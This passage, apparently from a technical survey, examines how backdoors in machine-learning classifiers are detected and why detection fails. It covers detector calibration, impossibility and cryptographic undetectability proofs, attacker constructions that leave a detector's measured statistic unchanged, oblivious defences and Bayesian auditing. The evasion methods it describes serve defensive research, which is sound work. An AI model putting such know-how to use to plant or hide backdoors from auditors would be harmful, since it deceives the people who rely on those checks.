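*IDEA* shows that a test can meet its false-alarm target without being useful. Two of the detectors it compared with STRIP can produce only a few distinct scores. Calibrating them for a 1% false-alarm rate put their thresholds at the highest possible score, so they never raised an alarm on any step, clean or triggered.

### What RPP guarantees

RPP (randomized probability perturbation) screens training images before the final model is trained. It trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, then makes three copies of each image with random noise added and records the largest change in any class probability for each copy. The image's score is the average of these three changes. A low score is suspicious, as low entropy is in STRIP. RPP sets its threshold using the scores of about 100 trusted clean images.

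With a target rate α, the false-alarm rate is at most

α + 1/(n + 1)

or about 6% for α = 5% and n = 100. This limit applies to the average over many possible calibration sets. For one particular set of 100 images, the true rate exceeds 10% about 6% of the time.

*RPP* checked the limit by dividing a pool of clean CIFAR-10 images into a calibration set and a test set. With 100 calibration images, the reported false-alarm rates were 4.0% to 5.5%. (*RPP* describes these as 95th percentiles over 300 repetitions, but the theory puts the 95th percentile at about 10%, so they look more like averages.)

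In the main experiments on balanced CIFAR-10 data, seven of the ten false-alarm rates were above 6%, and the highest was 19.6%. A likely reason is that the preliminary model had trained on the images under inspection but not on the calibration images. Its outputs would then be more stable for the inspected images, even clean ones, which would break the assumption that both sets of scores come from the same distribution.

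*RPP* also states a detection guarantee. It says that the test is certain to flag a triggered image if

trigger size ≥ σ · [Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

Here size is the L2 norm, and p is the probability of the target class for the triggered image. The boundary is ζ, and q is an upper limit on how often the model assigns noisy copies of the trigger-free image to the target class. The symbols σ and Φ⁻¹ mean the same as in CBD's guarantee.

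The published proof shows only that an image whose expected score is below the boundary must have a trigger at least as large as the limit. Strong noise masks a smaller trigger, so the target-class probability falls and the score rises. A trigger above the limit could still produce a high score. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.5 and q = 0.05, the limit is about 1.6. The test should miss a trigger of size 1, but it could also miss one of size 5 if noise easily disrupts the pattern.

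RPP still flagged 89% to 99% of triggered images for the ten attacks on balanced CIFAR-10, but these rates may not hold for an unknown trigger.

### A stream with no triggered images

All these detectors check individual images for triggers. If the stream contains no triggered image, normal entropies are almost no evidence of whether the model has a backdoor. A blend of two clean pictures contains no trigger, so a backdoored model classifies it much as a clean model would. The stress test was an exception because the entropies of its clean images were abnormal, whereas an ordinary backdoor leaves them normal.

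The tester can't easily fix this by checking more images, because the attacker decides when to use the trigger. If one image in a million carries it, a stream of 100,000 images has about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one, so even a detector with no errors would find nothing unusual more than 90% of the time. If the attacker is waiting for a particular occasion, no image before then will contain the trigger.

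A tester can't manufacture the missing evidence either without knowing the trigger. Stamping images with guessed patterns tests only those patterns.

A few alarms don't show that the model is compromised, since a clean model produces them too. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a tester should expect about 100 alarms from 10,000 clean images. A count of 150 would be five standard deviations too high if the rate were exactly 1%. But a boundary set from 2,000 clean images can easily have a true rate of 1.5%, which would produce 150 alarms without any triggers. Before blaming the model, the tester should look at the flagged images for a shared pattern or a shared label, and test the boundary again on fresh clean images. (How rare triggered images are also affects how much a single alarm is worth.)

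## Can any test rule out every backdoor?

Neural Cleanse and STRIP each miss some kinds of trigger, and newer tests catch some of these but miss others. Pichler and colleagues proved that no test can catch every backdoor without assumptions about the attacker. But their theorem shows less than it first seems to, and a defender can succeed in some formal settings.

### Detection as a guessing game

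Pichler and colleagues describe data with probability distributions. The clean distribution, P₀, gives the probability of every possible training example, meaning an image with its label. The attacker has another distribution, P_b, for backdoored examples, such as traffic signs with a white square and a false label.

A fair coin flip determines whether the training set is clean or backdoored. In a clean set, all N examples are independent draws from P₀. In a backdoored set, each example comes from P_b with probability γ and from P₀ otherwise. An ordinary training program turns the examples into a model, and the detector must classify the training set as clean or backdoored.

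The detector's risk is its probability of guessing wrong, which is the average of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate. A detector that flags everything has a risk of ½, the same as guessing at random. A detector achieves error level α if its risk is at most α for every pair of distributions that the theory allows. At an error level of 0.1, neither error rate can exceed 20%.

The theory has to exclude some pairs, because there is nothing to detect if P₀ and P_b are the same. Pichler and colleagues measure the gap between them by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. They require a distance of at least 1 − β and set β to 0.001 in their calculations, so clean and backdoored data hardly overlap, which should make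 detection easier.

They then compare four detectors:

| Detector | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Model only | The trained model and some clean examples |
| Training data | The training set and some clean examples |
| Clean distribution | The training set and P₀ |
| Both distributions | The training set, P₀ and P_b |

Neural Cleanse belongs in the top row. Each detector can do at least as well as the one above it because it can reproduce that detector's inputs. A detector with the training set can train a model, and one with P₀ can draw any number of clean examples. A proof that the clean-distribution detector must fail therefore also applies to the two above it.

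When both distributions are known, detection is a standard statistical problem. The best method is to calculate how probable the training set is under each hypothesis and choose the more probable one. If a tenth of the examples are poisoned and the distributions don't overlap, this method has a risk of 45% with one example and about 0.3% with fifty.

### The impossibility theorem

Without P_b, however, no detector can achieve an error level below ½ if there are infinitely many possible training examples. For any such detector, there is a clean distribution and a backdoor for which it does no better than random guessing. Collecting more clean examples doesn't help, since the theorem holds even for a detector that is given P₀ itself.

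Digital images are finite in number, and for them the theorem gives a minimum size for the training set. If there are K possible examples, N must be at least about

√(β · K · ln(1 / 2α))

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so K, the number of possible images, is about 10^7398. For an error level of 0.1, the training set would need more than 10^3697 examples, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. For images of handwritten digits, the minimum is 10^942, or 10^116 if every pixel is either black or white. Among the datasets that Pichler and colleagues checked, only small tables of measurements had an achievable minimum.

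The square root has the same origin as the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely. In the proof, all K possible examples are equally likely in clean data. The attacker draws a long list of examples at random, and every poisoned example is a random pick from this list. The list covers at most 0.1% of the possible examples, so P_b is as far from P₀ as the theory requires. But the detector doesn't have the list, and each example on it looks like any other clean example. The only clue is a repeated example in the poisoned training set, which becomes likely only when N approaches the square root of the list's length.

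### What the worst case looks like

One objection is that real images are nothing like uniformly random ones. If all possible images are equally likely, almost all look like static, and if their labels are equally random, a classifier has nothing to learn.

This objection does little to help the defender, because the same proof works if the clean distribution is spread evenly over any large set of correctly labelled photographs. With 50,000 training images, a set of about 1.6 trillion photographs is enough for the proof to rule out an error level of 0.1. Camera noise alone can produce far more variants of a single scene than that.

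A better objection is that the theory doesn't require the backdoor to work. The attacker's list in the proof contains ordinary examples with ordinary labels, and no trigger or target class. Averaged over the possible lists, and apart from the rare repeats, a model trained on such data is no more likely to respond to a trigger than a clean model, so a detector that misses this "backdoor" misses nothing dangerous. The theorem therefore shows that no detector can recognise every change to the training data, but it leaves open whether one could recognise every change that gives an attacker control of the model.

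The theorem also assumes that the attacker only supplies independently drawn poisoned examples and that someone else trains the model normally. Real attackers may choose their poisoned images as a coordinated set, control the training, or edit the weights. These options can only help them, so dropping the assumptions would not make universal detection possible.

Pichler and colleagues extend the result to image-level tests by treating the incoming image as one more training example. With infinitely many possible examples, no detector can guarantee an error rate below the probability of the rarer of two cases: a clean image sent to a clean model, and a triggered image sent to a backdoored model. If each happens half the time, the detector again can do no better than guessing. If triggered images make up 1% of cases, the limit is only 1%, which a detector can reach by never raising an alarm.

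### A two-dimensional example

Pichler and colleagues also construct a small example in which the backdoor does change the classifier. Each data point has two coordinates and a label of +1 or −1. Points labelled +1 scatter around (1, 1) and points labelled −1 around (−1, −1), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. The best classifier adds the two coordinates and outputs the sign of the sum.

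The detector multiplies each point by its label, which brings both groups together around (1, 1). It then reduces each point to one number:

0.981 × first coordinate + 0.196 × second coordinate

For clean data, these numbers follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.177. The detector compares the observed numbers with this curve using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

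The attacker knows the two weights. A point at (1, 1) with the label +1 moves to about (−1.7, 2.5) and gets the label −1. Multiplying by the new label gives (1.7, −2.5), and the weighted sum is 0.981 × 1.7 − 0.196 × 2.5, or about 1.18, the same as for the original point. Pichler and colleagues poisoned about half of 150 points in this way, and the test returned a p-value of 0.24, too high to raise an alarm. The classifier still learned different decision regions. The original rule labels (−1.7, 2.5) as +1 because the coordinates add up to 0.8, but the poisoned data label it −1.

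A second weighted sum, at right angles to the first, would expose this attack. Its weights are −0.196 and 0.981, and it averages about 0.8 for clean points and about −2.8 for poisoned ones, a gap of seven standard deviations. The example shows only that an attacker who knows which quantity a test measures can leave that quantity unchanged and alter something else.

### When universal detection is possible

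Pichler and colleagues also prove a positive result for data with few possible examples. The detector counts how often each possible example occurs in the training set and compares these frequencies with P₀. It raises an alarm if the total variation distance between them is at least γ(1 − β)/2, half the smallest shift that a backdoor could cause. An error level α is achievable if

α > 2K · exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / K²)

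Suppose a tenth of the data is poisoned, β is 0.001, and the target error level is 0.1. If only ten distinct examples are possible, about 26,500 training examples are enough. For the 512 possible black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels, the formula gives about 120 million. Fewer may be enough, but counting is clearly hopeless for photographs. The detector also needs the training set, not just the model.

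Another of their theorems gives the condition under which clean examples can replace knowledge of the attacker. For some restricted families of distributions, a program can learn from clean data alone to recognise data from elsewhere almost as well as if it had both distributions. In exactly those families, a detector with the training set and enough clean examples can come as close as desired to the detector that has P_b.

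Pichler and colleagues stress that backdoor detection can work in specific scenarios, as published successes show. They conclude that a detector has to assume something about the data or the attacker. They write that much published work makes no such assumption, so the methods it proposes must fail in many untested cases.

### Choosing what to assume

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They argue that, without assumptions, a trigger is just one more feature of the data. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to another picture then tended to make models trained on this data classify it as a cat. Each altered training image was a plausible picture of a cat with a correct label, so it is not obvious that a detector should flag it. ImageNet also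 has natural triggers. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes models towards the class "tennis ball".

Existing defences rely on different assumptions about backdoors. Some, like Neural Cleanse, assume that the trigger has a limited size or a certain shape. Others assume that triggered and clean examples form separate groups in the network's activations, or that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. A defence can fail when its assumption is false, and an attacker who knows the assumption can design a backdoor that violates it.

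Pichler and colleagues therefore want evaluations to let the attacker design the attack after seeing the test. An attacker can run a published test on a model before delivering it, but a defender rarely sees the attack in advance. The miss rate measured on attacks that ignore the test is likely to be lower than the rate for attackers who have studied it.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. This assumption is harder to violate without weakening the attack. If a planted trigger isn't the strongest feature, some other feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. Under this assumption, they prove guarantees for an algorithm that finds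 the poisoned examples.

The algorithm works on training data, so it doesn't help someone who has only the model. Measuring strength directly also takes a lot of computation. Khaddaj and colleagues illustrated the idea with a red square in 1% of CIFAR-10 images by training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical algorithm approximates strength instead.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

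Cryptographic research closes the gap left by Pichler and colleagues' theorem, because it concerns backdoors that do give an attacker control. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. The result holds for any classifier if the tester can only query it, and for certain simple kinds of network even if the tester has the weights and the training data.

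*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) proved that, for some deep networks, even a tester with unlimited computing power can do almost no better than guess whether a backdoor is present. The result covers networks that take whole-number inputs, compress them with a fixed layer of random weights, and then apply layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, rather than force a chosen label.

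If the proofs' cryptographic assumptions hold, a buyer who can only query a classifier can't rule out every backdoor by testing it. For a tester with full access to the weights, neither proof covers the convolutional networks and vision transformers on which researchers usually try backdoor tests. The proofs also don't show that the backdoors attackers use today are undetectable.

### A game that the defender can win

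These results concern tests that examine a model before anyone uses the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to judge one particular input at the time of use. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions. The functions output 0 or 1.
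2. Chance picks one input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger, and has to say which.

Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. If attackers could pick it, they could make the two cases look the same.

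The defender relearns the function it received. It uses that function to label a modest number of random inputs, learns a new function from these examples, and predicts the label of the suspicious input with the new function. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the result differs from the received function's label. A backdoor that affects few inputs will usually be absent from the examples, so the new function won't reproduce it.

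How well this works depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The best strategy fails with a probability roughly proportional to d · ε, up to the 50% failure rate of guessing. The constants in the proof give a failure rate of about 15 · d · ε for the voting strategy. With a VC dimension of 1,000, the defender wins at least about 90% of the time if the backdoor changes no more than one input in 150,000. A rarer backdoor is easier to defend against in this game because the examples are less likely to include an input that it changes.

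The guarantee is very weak for deep networks, whose VC dimension generally grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. With a VC dimension of ten million, the guarantee from the same formula covers only backdoors that change fewer than one input in 1.5 billion. The general strategy also takes exponential time, although Christiano and colleagues prove that it can run efficiently for any class that is efficiently learnable from examples. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, which is rich enough for an attacker to hide how a function works.

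Decision trees have a defence that is much faster than learning. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each possible series ends in a leaf that holds the label. The defender counts the questions used to classify the suspicious input and rejects the input if there are too many.

Suppose that inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, the original tree has 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor changes the label of at most one input in 2^40. The two trees give different labels to every input that reaches the same leaves as the trigger in both trees. If the trigger reached its leaves after a total of fewer than 40 questions, more than one input in 2^40 would reach the same leaves. At least one of the two leaves must therefore be 20 or more questions deep. The probability that a random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree is at most 1,000 /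 2^20, or about 0.1%. The deep leaf is thus almost always in the backdoored tree, and rejecting inputs that need 20 or more questions keeps both error rates at or below 0.1%.

This defence relies on how the tree computes its answer, and it needs to run the tree only on the suspicious input. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic and say that few examples exist. No comparable guarantee is known for image classifiers.

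The game also differs from an attack on an image classifier because its trigger is a random draw from the ordinary inputs. A real attacker chooses the trigger and can pick one that may never occur among ordinary pictures, such as a stop sign with a particular sticker in a particular place. The theorem doesn't apply to such a trigger.

CBD, the certified detector from Xiang and colleagues, allows attackers to choose their trigger, but it guarantees detection only when the trigger is small and robust to noise. They suggest combining it with training methods that provably prevent a model from learning weak backdoors. Together the two might cover every backdoor, with CBD detecting the strong ones and the training methods disabling the weak ones. However, those methods work only if the defender controls the training, so they can't help a buyer who suspects the trainer.

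### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defence that cleans every model, whether or not it has a backdoor, can work even when the backdoor is undetectable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare such defences to washing hands without first checking for germs.

The idea comes from older research on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Each of the three computations is wrong about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. This works even if the program is wrong about x + y itself, because the user never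 requests that sum directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to a model that predicts a number, when the true values are close to a linear function of the inputs. To check a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through it, queries the model at both, and extends a line through the two answers to estimate the value at the suspicious input. The defender chooses the points so that each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. The model must be accurate on most such inputs, which the defender can check beforehand with a small labelled sample. The median of many such estimates is then close to the true value, whatever the attacker did at or near the suspicious input.

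This is an advantage over adding random noise to the input, since an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* finds that a noise-based defence needs a known limit on how much the trigger changes the input.

The linear method can magnify an error in the two answers by a factor of up to 20 times the number of input values. For an input with 3,072 values, guaranteeing a prediction to within 0.1 would require the original model to be accurate to within about 0.0000016 on most inputs. The method also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). Photographs are not spread this way, and their labels are far from being a linear function of the pixels.

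Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to polynomials, for which errors grow much faster. For certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model. The distribution of this clean model is almost the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplied, so the attacker has practically no influence over the result.

These guarantees need no assumption about how the attacker built the model, but they do need one about the data. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because if the correct labels follow no pattern, the defender learns no more from querying the suspicious model than from collecting new labelled examples, and cleaning the model takes as much work as training a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that similar techniques could eventually work for real models.

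A buyer could also ask for proof that the training was honest. Cryptographic protocols let a trainer prove that a computation followed an agreed procedure, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* discusses using them for machine learning. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because an attacker can hide a backdoor by tampering with those alone. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach suits only buyers who specify the whole training procedure and pay someone else to run it, not those who rely on the seller's expertise or download a finished model.

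## How much should an alarm or a pass change an auditor's mind?

An auditor deciding whether to accept a model wants to know the probability that it has a backdoor. A test's error rates don't give this probability on their own, because it also depends on how likely a backdoor was before the test. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the model has a backdoor divided by the probability that it is clean. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the model has a backdoor divided by the probability of the same result if it is clean. For an alarm, this ratio is the test's power divided by its false-alarm rate. For a pass, it is the miss rate divided by the share of clean models that pass. A result with a ratio of 1 should leave the auditor's odds unchanged.

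### One alarm and one pass

Suppose 1% of the models in a public repository have backdoors, and a test detects all of them but also flags 16% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, the test flags all 100 backdoored ones and 1,584 of the 9,900 clean ones. A flagged model therefore has about a 6% chance of having a backdoor. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 1 / 0.16, or 6.25, which raises the odds of a backdoor from 1:99 to about 1:16.

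A 6% chance of a backdoor may still be enough to act on. If replacing the model costs a twentieth as much as the damage a backdoor would do, the model is worth replacing at any probability above 5%.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor before it is tested, and the test passes 64% of backdoored models and 84% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 64 backdoored and 756 clean ones would pass, so a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 10% to about 8%. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.64 / 0.84, or about 0.76.

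Both examples use error rates that Xiang and colleagues measured for Neural Cleanse in their CIFAR-10 comparison. The power of 100% is for a faint chessboard trigger that works on nine source classes, and the miss rate of 64% is for a four-pixel trigger that works on one source class. They counted an alarm that named the wrong target class as a miss, so fewer than 64% of the four-pixel models may have passed. If 4 of the 16 misses were such alarms, the pass rate would be 48%, and a pass would lower the chance of a backdoor from 10% to 6%.

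The starting probability is usually a judgement about the supplier and about who could have tampered with the model. After the alarm in the first example, the chance of a backdoor is 0.6% if the starting probability was 0.1%, and 86% if it was 50%. An auditor who is unsure of the starting probability can report results for several values.

### Why a pass has no single likelihood ratio

The miss rate depends on which backdoor the attacker chose. For each of the three backdoors in the CIFAR-10 comparison, the table shows how a pass from Neural Cleanse should affect the auditor's estimate that the backdoor is present, assuming the auditor initially gave it a 10% chance and ruled out any other backdoor.

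| Backdoor | Miss rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of a backdoor after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class | 64% | 0.76 | 8% |
| Chessboard, one source class | 84% | 1.00 | 10% |
| Chessboard, nine source classes | 0% | 0 | 0% |

(The zeros come from only 25 models. A true miss rate of 11% would also be compatible with the data, and would leave a 1.5% chance.)

An overall likelihood ratio requires an average of the test's miss rates for different backdoors, weighted by how likely attackers are to use each one. Experiments can't determine these weights, and attackers who read the results have a reason to choose a backdoor the test misses. Such a backdoor will always exist, since no test can catch every backdoor without assumptions about the attacker.

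A pass is therefore evidence only against the kinds of backdoor on which the test has been measured. Suppose an auditor assigns a 5% chance to the nine-class chessboard and a 5% chance to a backdoor that the test never detects. After a pass, the first chance falls to almost zero and the second rises slightly, to 5.3%. Repeating the test, or running another that also misses that backdoor, won't lower the second chance.

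### Alarms in a stream of images

The same calculation applies to image-level tests, where the starting probability can be far lower. If 10 of a million images carry a trigger, and the test flags all 10 along with 1% of clean images, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a thousand is real, even though each alarm has a likelihood ratio of 100.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.001%. To show that it is this low, an auditor would need to test about 300,000 clean images and get no false alarms. Sorting the alarms by label doesn't help much. If the model recognises 43 traffic signs and the false alarms are spread evenly, each class gets about 233 of them, give or take 15, so ten extra alarms for the target class wouldn't stand out. Alarms this weak justify only a response that takes little effort, such as taking a second photograph.

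### How little a small study establishes

All these calculations treat the error rates as known, but most studies estimate them from a handful of models. If a test's true error rate is e, the probability that it makes no errors on n independent models is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Models tested without an error | Highest compatible error rate |
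|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The original Neural Cleanse experiment detected all six backdoored models and passed all five distinct clean ones. An alarm's likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, so these results would make it infinite. But with so few models tested, the true detection rate could be as low as 61% and the true false-alarm rate as high as 45%, which would make the ratio only about 1.3. Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume that the tested models are a random sample of those an auditor will meet.

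Error rates are also uncertain in studies that recorded some errors. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the test raised false alarms on 4 of 25 clean models, a rate of 16% with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 36%. The estimated 6% chance of a backdoor after an alarm could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 18%.

### Studies without clean models

Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all defence papers test only backdoored models. This is a serious problem for an auditor, who cannot calculate either likelihood ratio without results from clean models.

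How much a result should change an auditor's mind depends partly on how often the test flags clean models. On Qiu and colleagues' deep networks, Neural Cleanse flagged three of the eight backdoored models and two of the eight clean ones, so an alarm had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a pass had one of 0.83. If the chance of a backdoor was 10% before the test, an alarm would raise it to 14% and a pass would lower it to 8.5%.

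Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pass doesn't rule out even the kinds of backdoor for which a test was designed.

They also warn against relying on AUC. They found that MNTD, a detector that learns from examples of clean and backdoored models, can have a good AUC and still be unusable on a single model. AUC measures only how well a test ranks backdoored models above clean ones, but an auditor with one model needs a threshold and the error rates there.

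### Held-out models in TrojAI

The US programme TrojAI produced some of the largest collections of models for measuring these rates. According to its final report, by Reese and colleagues, each detection round had three sets of clean and backdoored models. The organisers published the training set and kept the test and holdout sets secret. Research teams submitted their detectors as software packages, and NIST ran them on its own machines without a network connection.

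The teams could submit a new version about every twelve hours, so they could gradually tune a detector to the test set without seeing it. The holdout set was meant to reveal such tuning. In an image-classification round from February 2021, some detectors had overfitted to the public training models, since they did much better on those than on the secret ones. They apparently hadn't overfitted to the test set, because their results there weren't noticeably better than on the holdout set.

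For a later analysis, Reese and colleagues kept only detectors that met a minimum standard, including an AUC of at least 0.85. In the February 2021 round, the qualifying detectors from two teams had average AUCs of 0.90 and 0.91. In September 2022, 96 detectors from six teams qualified, with an average AUC of 0.924. These averages exclude weaker detectors, and the qualifying detectors were trained on labelled models from the same round.

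An AUC doesn't fix the likelihood ratios, but a rough conversion is possible. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.924 allows the following choices:

| False-alarm rate | Power | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 38 | 0.62 |
| 5% | 65% | 13 | 0.37 |
| 16% | 85% | 5.3 | 0.18 |

A strict threshold makes an alarm stronger evidence of a backdoor and a pass weaker evidence that the classifier is clean. An auditor who expects very few backdoors will usually want the strict threshold in the first row to avoid many false alarms, but a pass will then be only weak evidence.

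These rates may not carry over to other models. Reese and colleagues tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. Many that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although one team's detectors generalised better with each round. Results also varied within rounds. In September 2022, accuracy on backdoored models fell by more than 20% when none of the triggers was an Instagram-style filter. Accuracy was 76% for models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% for models with more. One team's detectors correctly classified 95% of models with one network design and 67% of those with another.

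Even a large collection of models covers few of the possible combinations of settings. Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they varied in the February 2021 round allow about 900 million models, and they could analyse about 300 of them.

Many detectors output a probability of a backdoor, but an auditor shouldn't automatically accept it. The early TrojAI detectors gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and teams learned to cap them because the scoring rule heavily penalized confident mistakes. Even a well-calibrated probability depends on the share of backdoored models in the collection used for calibration. In the February 2021 round, half of the models were backdoored, so a calibrated output of 90% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If a model had a 1% chance of a backdoor before the test, the same output would raise that chance to about 8%.

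### Reference models from the same pipeline

An auditor who knows how the supplier trained a model can build a closer comparison group. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer protection authority that secretly orders a model from a training service. The authority chooses the data and training recipe, so it can train its own models the same way. In the main experiments, it has 14 clean models, which differ only in their random seeds, and 14 with backdoors. The backdoors are semantic, meaning that a whole category of pictures unrelated to the model's classes activates them. For example, a model for ten everyday classes might label all fruit as "horse".

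The test runs two models on the same images and combines the differences between their logits into one distance. A model's score is its median distance from the clean reference models. The threshold is the one that maximises Youden's J on the reference models:

J = power − false-alarm rate

A perfect test has a J of 1, and guessing gives 0. For CIFAR-10 models with ordinary training, J was 0.86 when the comparison used held-out test images, meaning the test classified 26 of the 28 models correctly. J was 1 for models with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes to its input. Berta and colleagues classified each model with a threshold set from the other 27. K-Arm's J was between −0.07 and 0.36 on the same models, presumably because semantic backdoors have no small trigger to find.

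Berta and colleagues calculate that even a perfect result on 28 models shows only that J is at least 0.80. Even if none of the 14 clean models triggers an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 19%. They also tried 100 combinations of image sets, distance measures and ways of averaging before choosing their preferred ones, and the best of many combinations tends to look better than it is. On a face-recognition task with 100 classes, J ranged from −0.43 to 0.71 depending on the image set. In a mixed trial that included models trained to evade the test, the best J was about 0.7.

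J gives both error rates equal weight, which doesn't suit an auditor who expects few backdoors. A J of 0.5 could mean a power of 50% with no false alarms, or a power of 100% with a false-alarm rate of 50%. In the first case an alarm is conclusive, and in the second it only doubles the odds of a backdoor. Berta and colleagues note that the authority can use a different criterion to set the threshold.

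By one estimate, training the reference models costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, but the authority can reuse them for as long as the task stays secret. The method can't test a service that relies on the provider's private data, because the authority couldn't train comparable models.

An alarm doesn't necessarily mean a backdoor, because a provider that saved money by training for less time than agreed could also produce an unusually distant model. Customers would presumably want to know about that too. A pass applies only to the model the authority ordered. A provider that suspects a test can deliver a clean model and put backdoors in other customers' models.

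### Unpoisoned controls

Training several clean models also shows how much the false-alarm rate varies by chance. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested two methods that look for poisoned images in the training data. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups by the network's internal activations and flags the smaller group if it is small enough. Spectral signatures rank images by how far their activations lie from the class average along the direction of greatest variation. Tamang trained five networks with different seeds at each of four poisoning rates, including zero.

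Clustering flagged no images in any of the five clean runs on chest X-rays. On CIFAR-10, it flagged none in three clean runs, but 3.46% and 3.00% of the 50,000 images in the other two. The average across those five runs was 1.3%, but no single run had a rate close to that, and a study with only one clean run would probably have reported a false-alarm rate of zero. Tamang found no explanation for the difference.

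Clean models also provide a baseline for the attack. Tamang's clean CIFAR-10 networks assigned 3.9% of stamped images to the target class, compared with 97.2% for networks trained on 10% poisoned data. This difference confirms that the poisoned networks contained a backdoor. Clean models need checking too, since Reese and colleagues excluded one of TrojAI's language rounds from their analysis partly because some of the supposedly clean models were poisoned.

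### Combining tests

A second test helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, and two tests each detect every backdoor and flag 16% of clean models. An alarm from one test raises the chance to 6%. If the tests' false alarms are independent, both tests flag only 2.6% of clean models, and a second alarm raises the chance to 28%. If they always flag the same clean models, a second alarm leaves the chance at 6%.

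Reese and colleagues use Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 to explain the appeal of combining detectors. If every member of a jury is independently right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. But backdoor tests are often far from independent, because many rely on the same assumption, such as that the trigger is small.

Tamang's two methods both failed on CIFAR-10 when 10% of the training images were poisoned. Clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs. Spectral signatures and the combined score both had an AUC of 0.545, close to guessing. Clustering probably failed because it flags a group only if the group makes up at most 35% of its class, and at this poisoning rate half of the images in the target class were poisoned.

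Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures failed, but the even split may be the cause here too. When a class contains equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, its average lies midway between the two groups, so both are equally far from it. If so, both methods failed because they rely on poisoned images being a minority of their class, and a third method that relies on this would probably have failed too.

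An auditor who runs two tests can flag whatever either one flags, which reduces misses but adds false alarms, or flag only what both flag, which does the opposite. In one of Tamang's X-ray runs, clustering alone found all 235 poisoned images without a false alarm. Requiring both tests to agree cut this to 145 and didn't reduce false alarms, because there were none. To choose a rule, the auditor needs results from both tests on the same clean and backdoored models, because separate error rates don't show how often the tests fail together.

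### After an alarm

Follow-up checks can strengthen the evidence from a weak alarm, but their likelihood ratios have to be estimated on models that the first test flagged. For example, a small reversed trigger adds no evidence to a Neural Cleanse alarm, because every model that Neural Cleanse flags has one.

The auditor can first stamp the reversed trigger on fresh clean images to confirm that it works, then examine its appearance. A pattern that resembles the target class suggests a natural weakness, while an unrelated patch in one corner is more suspicious. Appearance isn't decisive, because the triggers reversed from Qiu and colleagues' deeper backdoored networks also tended to look like the target class.

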